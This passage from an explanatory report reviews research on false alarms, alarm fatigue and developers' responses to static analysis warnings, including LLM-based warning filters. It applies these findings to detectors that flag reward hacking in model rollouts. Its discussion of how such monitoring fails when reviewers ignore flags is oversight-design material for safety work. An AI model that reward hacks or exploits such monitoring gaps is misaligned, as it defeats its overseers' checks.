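A higher detection score means that participants distinguished failures from normal readings better. Students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group in accuracy or speed.

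The false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. Yet they controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, even on trials without an alert, so they were probably checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may damage trust in the aid as a whole. The aid with false alarms also gave 72 alerts, compared with eight from the aid that missed failures, so the interruptions alone may have been distracting.

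This is good evidence that false alarms can do more damage than the same number of misses, but it comes from groups of only eight students. The two faulty aids did not produce a statistically significant difference in how well students controlled the ball. Dixon and colleagues also note that some earlier findings of this kind may reflect how serious participants thought each error was.

Later results on reliance conflict. Manzey and colleagues found that students left nearly all unflagged containers alone even when 90% of the alarms were false. These students could not inspect containers, so watching more closely would not have helped them. But in a second experiment, students could inspect containers, and they again trusted the system's silence most when its alarms were least reliable, because it then missed the fewest bad containers. Manzey and colleagues list several other studies, including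 the one by Meyer and colleagues, in which one kind of error affected both compliance and reliance. It therefore seems safe to say that false alarms reduce compliance, but not that they always reduce reliance.

### The reliability below which an aid is worse than none

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. Below that level, people lose more by following its mistakes or checking its output than they gain from its help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an aviation study, puts the level at about 75% and notes that people may keep relying on an aid that falls below it.

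The gauge experiment shows that accuracy alone does not determine how a faulty aid affects its users. Both faulty aids were right 60% of the time, but only the one that gave false alarms made students clearly worse at detecting failures than they were with no aid.

An aid well above the threshold can also help less than one would expect from its accuracy. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often. The aid gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People combined these with their own judgement so poorly that their results were close to those of the least efficient models the researchers considered. Pairs of people working together made much better use of each other's judgements.

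The 70% figure can't serve as a minimum standard for reward hacking detectors. It counts every time an alarm correctly stays silent as a success, and in many of these experiments real failures were common. When 1% of rollouts are hacks, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The detector in the earlier worked example is right about 95% of the time, although 85% of its flags are wrong.

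### When ignoring an alarm is rational

Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check a flag and 15% of flags are real. If ignoring a real flag costs an hour of extra work later, the expected cost of ignoring any one flag is 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes. This is less than the 10 minutes needed to check it, so ignoring it is rational. If a missed hack instead costs eight hours, the expected cost of ignoring a flag is 0.15 × 480 = 72 minutes, and ignoring it is an error. In general, checking is worthwhile when

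share of flags that are real > cost of a check / cost of ignoring a real flag

With these numbers, the break-even share is about 17% when a miss costs an hour and about 2% when it costs eight hours.

Now suppose a miss does waste eight hours, but repeated false alarms have convinced the reviewer that only 1% of flags are real. The reviewer then expects to lose only 4.8 minutes on average by ignoring a flag, so skips them all. A second reviewer knows that 15% are real but has 20 flags and only an hour, so checks six and leaves 14. The first reviewer has lost trust in the detector, and evidence of its accuracy would change that reviewer's behaviour. The same evidence wouldn't help the second, who is short of time and needs more of it, quicker checks or fewer flags.

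Reviewers may also lack an incentive to investigate flags. If the reviewer loses the 10 minutes and somebody else loses the eight hours, the reviewer may ignore a flag even with accurate beliefs and enough time to investigate it.

The students in the first chemical plant experiment had seen the alarm system's true record, so mistaken beliefs about its accuracy probably don't explain why many ignored it. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. When they had no way to check an alarm, ignoring it earned more points on average if fewer than half of alarms were true. Ignoring alarms also left more time for ordering chemicals, and students who faced less reliable alarms completed more orders.

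In the second experiment, 80 students could inspect a container before deciding. An inspection was always accurate but took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. With this option, students rarely ignored alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students inspected most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. This group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Students whose alarms were 90% true often acted without checking and made the right decision on 87%.

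All this checking reduced the number of orders students completed. The three groups with the least reliable alarms averaged 60.5 orders per student, compared with 74.7 in the corresponding groups of the first experiment. When only 10% of alarms were true, an inspection raised the expected score for that container from 1.6 points to 2. But in the eight seconds an inspection took, a student working at the earlier pace could earn a little over one point from orders, so ignoring the alarms would have earned more. Students seem to have been more reluctant to miss a bad container than to rework a good one, although the scoring treated the two mistakes equally.

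In a third experiment, with 60 students, the researchers lengthened the inspection to about 14 seconds. Only three students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added another task, and this time the workload affected how well being able to check alarms prevented the cry-wolf effect. The students were apparently willing to check unreliable alarms even when each check took longer, but other work could interfere.

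### What restores trust

Letting people verify an alarm is the best supported remedy in these experiments, and it did not require more accurate alarms. But the conditions were favourable, because people could check an alarm quickly and conclusively. Reading a long transcript may take much longer and still leave a reviewer unsure whether the model cheated.

Graded alarms, which indicate how urgent or how certain a warning is, have had more modest effects. In the cockpit alarm experiment, the signals ranged from green with a low-urgency sound to red with a high-urgency one. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation based on that work, reports that response rates varied modestly with how critical the alarm was. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which reduced the harm done by unreliability. But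 this benefit may fade if false alarms sound just as urgent as real ones. An estimate of certainty is more useful in principle, since a reviewer could start with the flags most likely to be real, though the benchmarking experiment suggests that people will not necessarily use it well.

Explaining why a false alarm happened may help people judge whether it is a sign of a bad system. Breznitz devoted a chapter to attempts to restore credibility by explaining what had caused false alarms. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on public hazard warnings, recommends such explanations, along with openness about what forecasters do not know. It points out that people can mistake a near miss for a false alarm, such as when a storm turns away at the last moment after a sound warning. The note offers guidance and does not test it experimentally, so it does not establish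 how much trust an explanation restores.

Feedback on outcomes mainly makes people's beliefs more accurate. After the practice session with the buzzer, students in the chemical plant experiment estimated the system's hits and errors fairly closely. This should help when people trust a detector less than it deserves, but it will not help much if the detector is poor. In the gauge experiment, false alarms still slowed responses even though the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. Feedback also depends on somebody finding out which alarms were real. A reviewer who has stopped opening flags will not notice that the detector has improved unless a colleague checks some of them.

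## Why developers ignore or abandon static analysis tools

Many software developers use static analysis tools, which check a program's code for mistakes without running it. Many of the tools' warnings are wrong, and developers, unlike students in a laboratory experiment, can often uninstall a tool they find unreliable. Researchers have asked developers why they ignore these tools or stop using them. A few studies also use records of what developers did with the warnings, which matter because people may not behave as they say they would.

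### How a tool comes to give right and wrong warnings

A static analyser searches code for violations of a set of rules. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied three Java tools with between 325 and 618 rules each. Some rules match simple patterns in the text, while others trace the values a variable could take as the program runs.

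*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) gives an example of a correct warning. Code in the X Window System, which draws the screen on many Unix computers, was meant to check whether a program was running with administrator privileges by calling geteuid() and comparing the result with 0. The programmer left out the parentheses, so the code compared the function's address in memory with 0 instead. That address is never 0, so the check never worked, and any local user could take full control of the machine. An analyser can catch this mistake because the comparison makes no sense whatever the rest of the program does.

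*Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009), a study of the core of the Linux operating system, describes a false warning. An analyser reported that a network driver could run past the end of a block of memory. A veteran developer marked the report as a true bug, then changed it to a false positive a day later after reading the code that called the driver. The suspect lines were correct because they ran only on 64-bit systems, where one type of integer is twice the size of another.

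No analyser can be right about every program. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then writes past the end of a list. The calculation contains no such error, so the error happens only if the calculation finishes. A tool that always judged such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. When an analyser cannot settle a case, it must either warn and risk a false alarm or give no warning and risk missing a real error.

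Many errors have simpler causes. Cui and colleagues examined 270 false alarms and 80 misses that the tools' own developers had confirmed and fixed. In 101 of these, the tool mishandled a feature of the language or a code library. In 21 others, the rule was flawed. One rule was meant to discourage programmers from directly creating threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), but it also flagged Runnable, which only describes a task to run.

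### What Coverity learned from its customers

Bessey and colleagues turned an academic bug-finding tool into a commercial product, Coverity, in 2002. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it. To win a customer, a salesperson and an engineer would visit the company, run the tool on its code in the morning and present the results that afternoon, which left them no time to weed out false warnings.

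In Coverity's experience, problems easily arose when more than 30% of warnings were false alarms. Users ignored the tool and missed the true bugs among the false ones. As they lost trust, they also dismissed complicated true bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20% of warnings in its established checks. When it had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

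The first few reports mattered most. If roughly the first three were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. If false reports occur at random, a tool with a false alarm share of 30% has only about a 3% chance that its first three reports are all false. For the detector in the earlier worked example, with a share of 85%, the chance is about 61%. An obviously silly false alarm did particular harm because an expensive tool needed a champion inside the customer's company, and the champion's rivals could use the mistake against them.

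Coverity's customers also rejected correct warnings. When the tool reported that the body of a loop could never run, one programmer replied that a loop always runs at least once. Another insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Arguing with such people lost sales, so the company tried to bring more of their colleagues into the meeting, hoping one would recognise the bug. Coverity also automatically reapplied users' labels when the same warning appeared in later runs, so a real bug that someone had labelled a false positive could stay hidden.

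For many years, Coverity left out its checks for concurrency errors, in which threads interfere with each other, because these errors were too difficult to explain to many users, even though finding them was not too difficult. Its analysis for suppressing false alarms became much more sophisticated because users never had to understand it.

These are a vendor's recollections, without counts of how many customers lost trust at each level, so the 30% figure is a rule of thumb. It is still informative, since the company's income depended on keeping customers. Bessey and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the false alarm share, as is common in this field. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found only nine papers that reported an actual false positive rate.

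The 20% target would be hard for a reward hacking detector to meet. If the detector catches 90% of hacks and 1% of rollouts are hacks, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.2% or lower. If 20% of rollouts are hacks, a rate of 5.6% would meet the target.

### What developers say they would accept

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 Microsoft developers and received 375 responses. They asked how large a share of false warnings each developer would tolerate. Ninety per cent would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to stay below 15–20%, although about half of the respondents would already reject a tool at 15%.

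Few respondents reported giving up a tool because of false alarms. Only 9%, about 34 people, had used an analyser and then stopped. Their three main reasons were that their team no longer required it (24%), that they could not find a suitable tool (21%), often because of their programming language, and that they had moved to a team or company that did not use one (18%). Another 30% of all respondents did not use analysers at all, and false alarms may have put some of them off. But a developer who claims to tolerate at most 5% false alarms may well keep using a tool with a much higher rate if the team requires it.

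Respondents also ranked the worst problems with analysers. False alarms came third, after unsuitable default checks and badly written warnings, while missed bugs came 14th out of 15. Yet when developers had to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed bugs, they split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms. One likely reason false alarms ranked higher as a problem is that they interrupt work, while a missed bug goes unnoticed until it causes trouble, and even then few people blame the analyser.

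Interviews give a similar picture. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them at one large company. All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile, but most had complaints:

| Subject of complaint | Developers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 17 |
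| Fitting it into their work | 15 |
| The output, including false alarms and the number of warnings | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 9 |

Some of these developers thought false alarms would be less of a burden if the tool presented its results better. The study included only developers who had used such tools, so it cannot explain why others never try them.

False alarms look more dominant in reviews of the literature. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on analysers that look for security flaws. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a problem, almost twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poor output. But this measures how often researchers mention a problem, and they may mention it because earlier papers did.

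### What developers do with the warnings

Between February 2006 and December 2007, Coverity scanned the Linux kernel 77 times and produced 2,125 reports. No policy required anyone to read them. Developers who triaged a report marked it as a true bug, a false positive or "unsure". Guo and Engler found that developers triaged 61% of the reports, and that the type of bug best predicted whether a report would be triaged.

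The table shows the nine types with enough reports to compare the first scan with later ones. Rank 1 is the lowest share of false alarms among all 12 types.

| Type of bug reported | False alarm rank | Reports | Triaged, first scan | Triaged, later scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer used before a check that it is valid | 2 | 256 | 65% | 48% |
| Memory or other resource never released | 4 | 302 | 52% | 56% |
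| Value read before it is set | 5 | 64 | 84% | 88% |
| Code that can never run | 6 | 266 | 71% | 88% |
| Null (empty) pointer used | 7 | 505 | 54% | 46% |
| Overrun of a fixed-size block of memory | 8 | 288 | 74% | 82% |
| Negative result used unsafely | 10 | 42 | 36% | 43% |
| Memory used after release | 11 | 225 | 72% | 41% |
| Null result used unsafely | 12 | 153 | 72% | 37% |

Developers triaged 72% of the first reports from the two least accurate checks, but only 41% and 37% of the later ones. A general loss of interest cannot explain this, because the triage rate rose for five of the other seven types. Difficulty doesn't easily explain it either, since developers were willing to examine the same types of report at first. This is the best evidence here that false alarms cause people to ignore later warnings, although it comes mainly from two checks. Across all 12 types, those with a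 higher share of false alarms tended to have lower triage rates, but with so few types the correlation of −0.49 could be due to chance.

The history of each file shows a smaller effect. Developers triaged 67% of the reports in a file's next scan if they had marked an earlier report there as a true bug, 56% if they had marked one as a false positive, and 50% if they had ignored the earlier reports. They were therefore more likely to triage new reports in a file that somebody looked after, even after a false positive, than in one where earlier reports had been ignored.

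Developers confirmed and fixed only 8% of the reports they triaged, or about 100 of the original 2,125. Guo and Engler suggest that some developers may have left known errors in place to mark suspect code for a proper review later.

Teams rarely adjust their tools to reduce unwanted warnings. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, surveyed 56 developers who used analysers. More than half configured them only at the start of a project, and 16% never did. Unsuitable default checks were the worst problem at Microsoft. Many developers may therefore be putting up with warnings they could switch off, as hospital staff did when they left the default alarm limits in place.

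Vassallo and colleagues also inspected 176 popular open-source projects. Two-thirds had set up at least one analyser, but only 37% told contributors they had to use one. Enforcement was more common in the most popular quarter of projects (66%) than in the least popular (18%).

The developers in this survey said they rarely ignored warnings. Vassallo and colleagues themselves cite an earlier finding that developers removed only about 10% of warnings while fixing bugs. The two results are not directly comparable, because developers can also remove warnings at other times and the survey excluded people who did not use analysers. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

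### Explanations, timing, fixes and owners

Poor explanations may hurt adoption as much as false alarms do, and the two are hard to separate. Developers who don't understand a warning often call it false, so a false alarm share based on their labels partly measures how well the tool's warnings are explained. One kernel developer described to Guo and Engler skipping reports that looked false without knowing the code well enough to be sure. A probe that gives reviewers only a suspicion score would probably have the same problem, even if its flags were accurate.

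The timing of warnings matters because developers forget the details of code they wrote weeks ago. In interviews by Johnson and colleagues, one developer said of these tools, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." About three-quarters of the Microsoft respondents would wait no more than a few minutes for results. Linux developers marked as "unsure" 54% of the reports they triaged after more than a year, compared with 17% of those they triaged sooner. The delay may not have caused all the uncertainty, since people tend to leave the hardest reports until last. Google and Facebook later paid close attention to when developers saw warnings.

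Developers also want to know how to fix the problem. The difficulty Johnson and colleagues heard about most often was missing or badly designed quick fixes, which change the code automatically. At Microsoft, the lack of suggested fixes ranked fifth, behind false alarms and slow analysis. But some developers distrust automatic changes, and one had to repair the results by hand. Suggested fixes make correct warnings easier to act on, but they don't reduce the number of false positives.

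Some warnings go unanswered because nobody is responsible for the code. In Coverity's sales meetings, people shown a serious bug replied that they were only "the security guy" or that the author had left years ago. The engineer who ran the tool every night often only had to make sure it finished without an error, and had little reason to care what it found. In Linux, developers triaged 71% of reports in files less than two years old but 54% in older files, whose authors were less likely to still be active.

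Managers can have a reason to prefer a worse tool. One Coverity customer had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors the tool had found. A new version then reported 3,600, and the manager was furious that the team's progress seemed to have vanished. Some companies avoided this problem by never upgrading. Better accuracy would not have helped, because the manager wanted the number of reported bugs to fall.

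### Why some security practitioners prefer false alarms

A missed security flaw can do far more harm than an afternoon spent on false warnings. For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who had worked with security analysers. Nearly all preferred extra false alarms to extra missed flaws. An engineer who worked on car sensors, where a bug could cost millions or endanger lives, did not mind ten false alarms. A healthcare developer would accept five to avoid one miss. Some interviewees considered a tool practical even if 80% or more of its warnings were false.

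The same interviews show the limits of this tolerance. One developer of web server software was willing to read through 100 false alarms to find real flaws, but the commercial tools the team tried had found none, so the team did without them. Another participant had told an employer that a tool with 80% false warnings was a waste of time. A third still used such a tool but found that even the correct warnings were rarely serious. If 20% of warnings are real, checking them is worthwhile only when the harm from ignoring a real one outweighs the effort of five checks, which may not be the case for a trivial flaw.

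These practitioners therefore disagree with the Microsoft survey less than they seem to. They had security flaws in mind, while Christakis and Bird asked about analysers in general, and both groups described what they would accept in principle. Only one of the 20 had tested a long list of candidates when choosing a tool. Most relied on reputation, cost, ease of use or what their company required, so few could have known how many flaws their tool missed.

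Many practitioners also opposed letting developers decide which warnings count as false. One warned that developers might dismiss a new flaw because it resembled something harmless they had seen before, and Coverity's engineers had observed something similar. But the people who insist on seeing every warning do not always have to deal with them. A 2024 conference poster by Ami and colleagues quotes a developer whose team had to get past the analyser's tests before the security team would give its approval. The team worked late into the night to clear the warnings, under what the developer called "extreme pressure" to bypass the tests.

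## How Google and Facebook got developers to act on warnings

Engineers at Google and Facebook ignored their companies' static analysis tools, but both companies later got them to fix thousands of the bugs these tools found. The people who built the tools have described what went wrong and what they changed. They had reason to make their work look good, but they also had records of what engineers did with the warnings.

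### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs searches Java programs for patterns that often lead to bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes how a small team tried three times to make the tool part of engineers' daily work.

In 2006, the team began running FindBugs over Google's entire codebase every night and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard, because it was outside their usual workflow and separating new warnings from old ones was distracting.

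The team then triaged new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week working through the backlog. Of the 9,473 warnings, they reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of those reviewed), and fixed only 640 (16%). False alarms can't fully explain the low fix rate, since engineers thought far more warnings deserved a bug report than were fixed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Triage by hand also took too much work to continue at Google's scale.

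For the third attempt, the team posted warnings during code review. Every change to Google's code needs another engineer's approval, and the two discuss it in a web-based tool. FindBugs ran automatically on each proposed change and added its warnings as comments. Engineers could hide false positives and filter out low-confidence warnings. Google dropped this system when it replaced its review tool in 2011. By then, engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of effective false positives, and colleagues saw different warnings for the same code because they set their own filters. An engineer could clean up one kind of problem and then find teammates adding it back. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that the results often arrived late or were out of date. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google used FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them used it just once.

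Both companies now recommend showing warnings at code review. Google's third attempt did that and still failed, so good timing was not enough.

### A ceiling on unwanted warnings

Google had more success with its compilers. Engineers ignored compiler warnings, so the compiler teams turned some checks into errors that stopped the code from building. Before enabling an error, they fixed every existing instance in the codebase. Google surveyed engineers who had received these fixes, and 57% were happy with them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. Because a false alarm that stops correct code from building is very disruptive, Google allowed no effective false positives in these checks.

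Google built the Tricorder platform for checks that could not meet this standard. It posts warnings as comments during code review, by default only on lines the author has changed. Sadowski and colleagues required each check to be easy to understand, to have a clear fix and to find problems that mattered. Engineers also had to feel that at least 90% of a check's warnings pointed to a real issue. To test this, the Tricorder team ran checks over existing code and examined a sample of the results by hand.

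Google judged checks by effective false positives, the warnings on which developers take no positive action, because engineers decide whether to act based on what they think of a warning. For example, one check flagged calls to a text-formatting function with too many arguments. About once a week, an engineer complained that the warning was wrong because the arguments matched the placeholders in the text. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder %s and the engineers had used others. A more accurate analysis could not have solved this problem, but the complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain the restriction.

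Engineers can respond to a Tricorder comment by clicking a button. "Not useful" records a complaint and offers to send a bug report to the team that owns the check. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction, and the author can click "Apply fix" to accept a suggested one. For each check, Google calculated

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

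A check whose rate reached 10% went on probation, and its author had to show progress. Google could switch off a check immediately if its rate went above 25%. By 2018, the policy was to disable any check above 10% until its author had improved it, although the Tricorder team rarely had to remove one for good. One developer got a code documentation check off probation by bringing its rate below 10%, but then introduced a bug that made the rate jump. The developer traced the cause from engineers' clicks and bug reports and released a fix about nine weeks later.

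This arrangement moved much of the burden of a noisy check from its users to its author. With personal filters, engineers could hide a bad check, and its author might never find out. After Google removed these filters, it learned that a C++ style checker had also been checking files in another language, Objective-C. Objective-C developers had hidden all its results.

In 2014, the not-useful rate across Tricorder was about 5%. The rate covers only warnings that people clicked on, so it leaves out effective false positives that engineers silently ignored. Suppose engineers see 100 warnings, click "Please fix" or "Apply fix" on 27, click "Not useful" on three and ignore the other 70. The not-useful rate is 3/30, or 10%, but 73% of the warnings are effective false positives. Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 results a day, while reviewers clicked "Please fix" 716 times and people clicked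 "Not useful" 48 times. Most of the remaining results were on unchanged lines, where engineers did not see them by default, but Google had no way to measure how many warnings people had viewed. Clicks also undercount successes, because many engineers fix the code in their own editor. Sadowski and colleagues treat the not-useful rate as a sign of how annoyed developers are, which seems about right.

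Google chose the 10% ceiling somewhat arbitrarily, but found that it worked well and that similar systems elsewhere used the same figure. Use of Tricorder grew quickly. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while people were clicking "Not useful" 250 times a day. But Google changed many things at once, including the timing, messages, suggested fixes and filters, so we can't tell from its records how much of the success came from the ceiling.

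### The same analyser at two different times

Facebook changed fewer things at once. Its analyser, Infer, looks for crashes and other errors in the company's mobile apps and server code. The Infer team first ran it every night on the entire Android codebase, read through the list of issues, and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers they thought best placed to fix them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues.

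The team then ran Infer on each change as a developer submitted it for review, and posted the warnings as comments. The fix rate rose from near 0% to over 70%.

False alarms cannot explain why developers ignored the first list, because the analyser stayed the same and so, as far as the team knew, did its share of false alarms. The small number of reports is not a serious weakness, since if developers had been willing to fix 70% of them, a list of 20 to 30 would almost never have produced a fix rate near zero.

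It is less clear which part of the change got developers to act on warnings. At review, developers still had the code in mind, and the person who saw a warning had usually just written the faulty lines. Facebook's developers gave both of these reasons. Reviewers could also see whether the author had ignored a warning, and the code was easier to change before its release.

The bugs also differed, because the nightly list covered the whole codebase while the comments covered only errors that the change had introduced. An error that has survived testing and months of use is more likely to be harmless. When Google asked engineers about errors caught by the same compiler checks, they considered 74% of those caught while building new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already checked in. Part of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from showing developers more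 important bugs.

The comparison also doesn't show that false alarms are unimportant, because Infer had fairly few of them both times. Given Google's third FindBugs attempt, developers seem likely to act on warnings only if they come at a good time and are usually worth reading.

A long list of warnings can still be useful to people whose job is to read it. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, sends its most reliable kinds of warning straight to the developer as review comments. Others go to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to block the change, and the rest go on a full list that security engineers search during their own reviews. About a third of Zoncolan's categories ran at code review. In six months, it caught 211 severe security problems at code review and another 122 through the full list.

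### What a low ceiling leaves out

A limit on the share of warnings that are false is hardest to meet when the fault is rare. If one piece of code in a thousand has the fault, a check that catches 90% of cases must wrongly flag no more than about 0.01% of sound code to keep false warnings to 10% of the total. Tricorder's criteria also called for warnings to occur with "a small but noticeable frequency", which counts against even accurate checks for rare faults.

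A check with 30% unwanted warnings is a nuisance if it finds spelling mistakes, but may be well worth having if it finds flaws that let attackers steal users' data. Google's ceiling on unwanted warnings did not vary with the severity of the fault. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that the stricter rule for compiler errors excludes many serious problems, because a tool cannot always detect them correctly or repair them automatically. Checks for some of these problems can run at code review instead, but only if fewer than 10% of their warnings are unwanted.

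Faults that are hard to prove are also more likely to be missed. To find some bugs, an analyser has to follow a value through several functions, which makes mistakes more likely. In 2018, the analyses in wide use at Google were relatively simple. The company gave several reasons for not deploying more sophisticated ones, including the infrastructure they would need and the work of reducing false positives. Facebook did deploy more sophisticated analyses. In 2017, it looked at fixes for data races (a type of concurrency error), security flaws and uses of null pointers. In each category, more than half the fixes were for bugs that spanned more than one function, which a tool that examined each function separately would have missed.

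Facebook also accepted a lower fix rate for concurrency errors. Developers fixed roughly 50% of the ones Infer reported, compared with over 70% of its earlier general reports, but said they valued the concurrency reports because such errors are hard to find by other means. Coverity, by contrast, had left out its concurrency checks for years because users found them hard to understand.

Google dealt with part of the problem by letting teams opt in to other analyses. By January 2018, it offered about 70 of these, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. Specialised security and privacy teams could also see noisier results, hidden from other engineers, while browsing the code. The ceiling therefore limited what most engineers saw by default more than it limited what Google could look for.

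### Filtering warnings with language models

A company could keep a noisy analyser but show developers a shorter list by having a language model read each warning with the surrounding code and dismiss those it classifies as false. This could save a lot of work, since *Beyond regex* (Krispin and Ziv, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the results from security analysers can be false positives. But the model may also dismiss real bugs, and nobody may look at them again.

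*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 433 warnings from the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Staff had already classified all of them, 328 as false. Tencent's own analyser checks each code change, and developers must review every warning. If a developer considers a warning false, a second person checks it. Each round takes about ten minutes.

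Simply asking a model whether a warning was real worked badly. Depending on the model, this removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms, but also 16% to 38% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, first used static analysis to work out the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected error. A language model agent then judged whether these conditions could all hold together. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but still lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs. False alarms fell from 76% of warnings to between 7% and 17%, close to Google's ceiling.

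Du and colleagues found that filtering cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning, depending on the method, far less than ten minutes of a developer's time. The greater loss comes from real bugs that the filter discards. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs. At 10 to 20 minutes per false alarm, it saved roughly 50 to 100 hours, or about four to eight hours for each bug it lost. If an average missed bug does more harm than that time is worth, the company would do better to keep reading the warnings. Du and colleagues suggest using the filter to replace one of the two rounds of review, so that a person still sees every warning. They also report that the model's explanations cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three, and helped even when they contained mistakes.

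The losses were greater on code from the drivers that connect Android phones to their hardware. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four GPT-5.5-based filters on 200 warnings, 40 of which pointed to real bugs. The filters included Codex, a general coding agent, and BugLens, an earlier filter designed for this task.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | False alarm share of the rest |
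|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 62% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 56% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 56% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 59% |

Codex and BugLens let the language model make the final decision. They produced shorter lists than EVIDENT, but these lists were hardly more reliable, because the filters threw out real bugs along with the false alarms. Telling Codex to be careful kept seven real bugs that it would otherwise have thrown out and had almost no downside, but Codex still lost more than a quarter of the real bugs.

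One reason is that dismissing a warning is harder than confirming it, because the model has to rule out every way to trigger the bug instead of finding just one. In one driver, the code checked that a number was no greater than 16 before using it to fill a list of 16 items. A large negative number passes this check, but the program then stores it in a smaller type of integer, where it can become 17 and cause a write past the end of the list. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had both missed this bug.

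EVIDENT, Li and colleagues' system, gives the language model a more limited task, which is to write a small program that sets up the suspicious code for a precise static analyser to examine. EVIDENT checks that the model has not excluded inputs that might trigger the error, and dismisses the warning only if the analyser then rules out the error. This cost about $0.50 per warning, compared with $1.20 for Codex, and took about ten minutes of computing time. EVIDENT lost none of 40 bugs, which is a good result, but the sample is too small to exclude a loss rate of several per cent. This safer method also left 58 false alarms among 98 warnings, far more than Google's ceiling allows.

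How well a filter works depends heavily on which warnings it is given. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) reports that coding agents cut the false positive rate on a public security benchmark from over 92% to as little as 6.3%. But models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used four sets of warnings that the models had not seen. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a filter dismisses every false alarm and no real bugs. The best model's score ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, usually did not help.

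These studies compared the models' decisions with labels on past warnings, but did not measure whether developers who received the shorter lists fixed more bugs. This gap matters because Facebook's developers ignored a list of warnings that the team believed was at least 80% correct.

*BitsAI-Fix* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to repair violations of coding rules. After its full launch, more than 5,000 developers used it to fix over 12,000 issues, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many they would have fixed anyway. Google's FlowAgent suggests repairs for failures in code that developers are still working on. According to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), developers opened the suggested repair for 22% of the changes that received one, and applied it for just under 10%. Of the changes where they opened a repair during code review, they applied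 it in 38%, compared with 60% when they opened it in the code editor. Earlier help may be more useful, or developers who open a suggestion while editing may be more willing to use it.

Language models increasingly receive warnings as well as filter them, and they respond differently from people. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models that revised their programs in response to an analyser's security warnings. In one test, 39% to 52% of the working programs that the analyser flagged were secure. A developer might have ignored these false alarms, but the models tended to act on them and sometimes broke working code. One such change makes a server accept connections only from its own machine, a fault that doesn't appear until deployment. Telling the models to ignore unsuitable warnings was not enough, so the paper recommends removing those warnings before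 they reach the model.

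## How often current reward hack detectors raise false alarms

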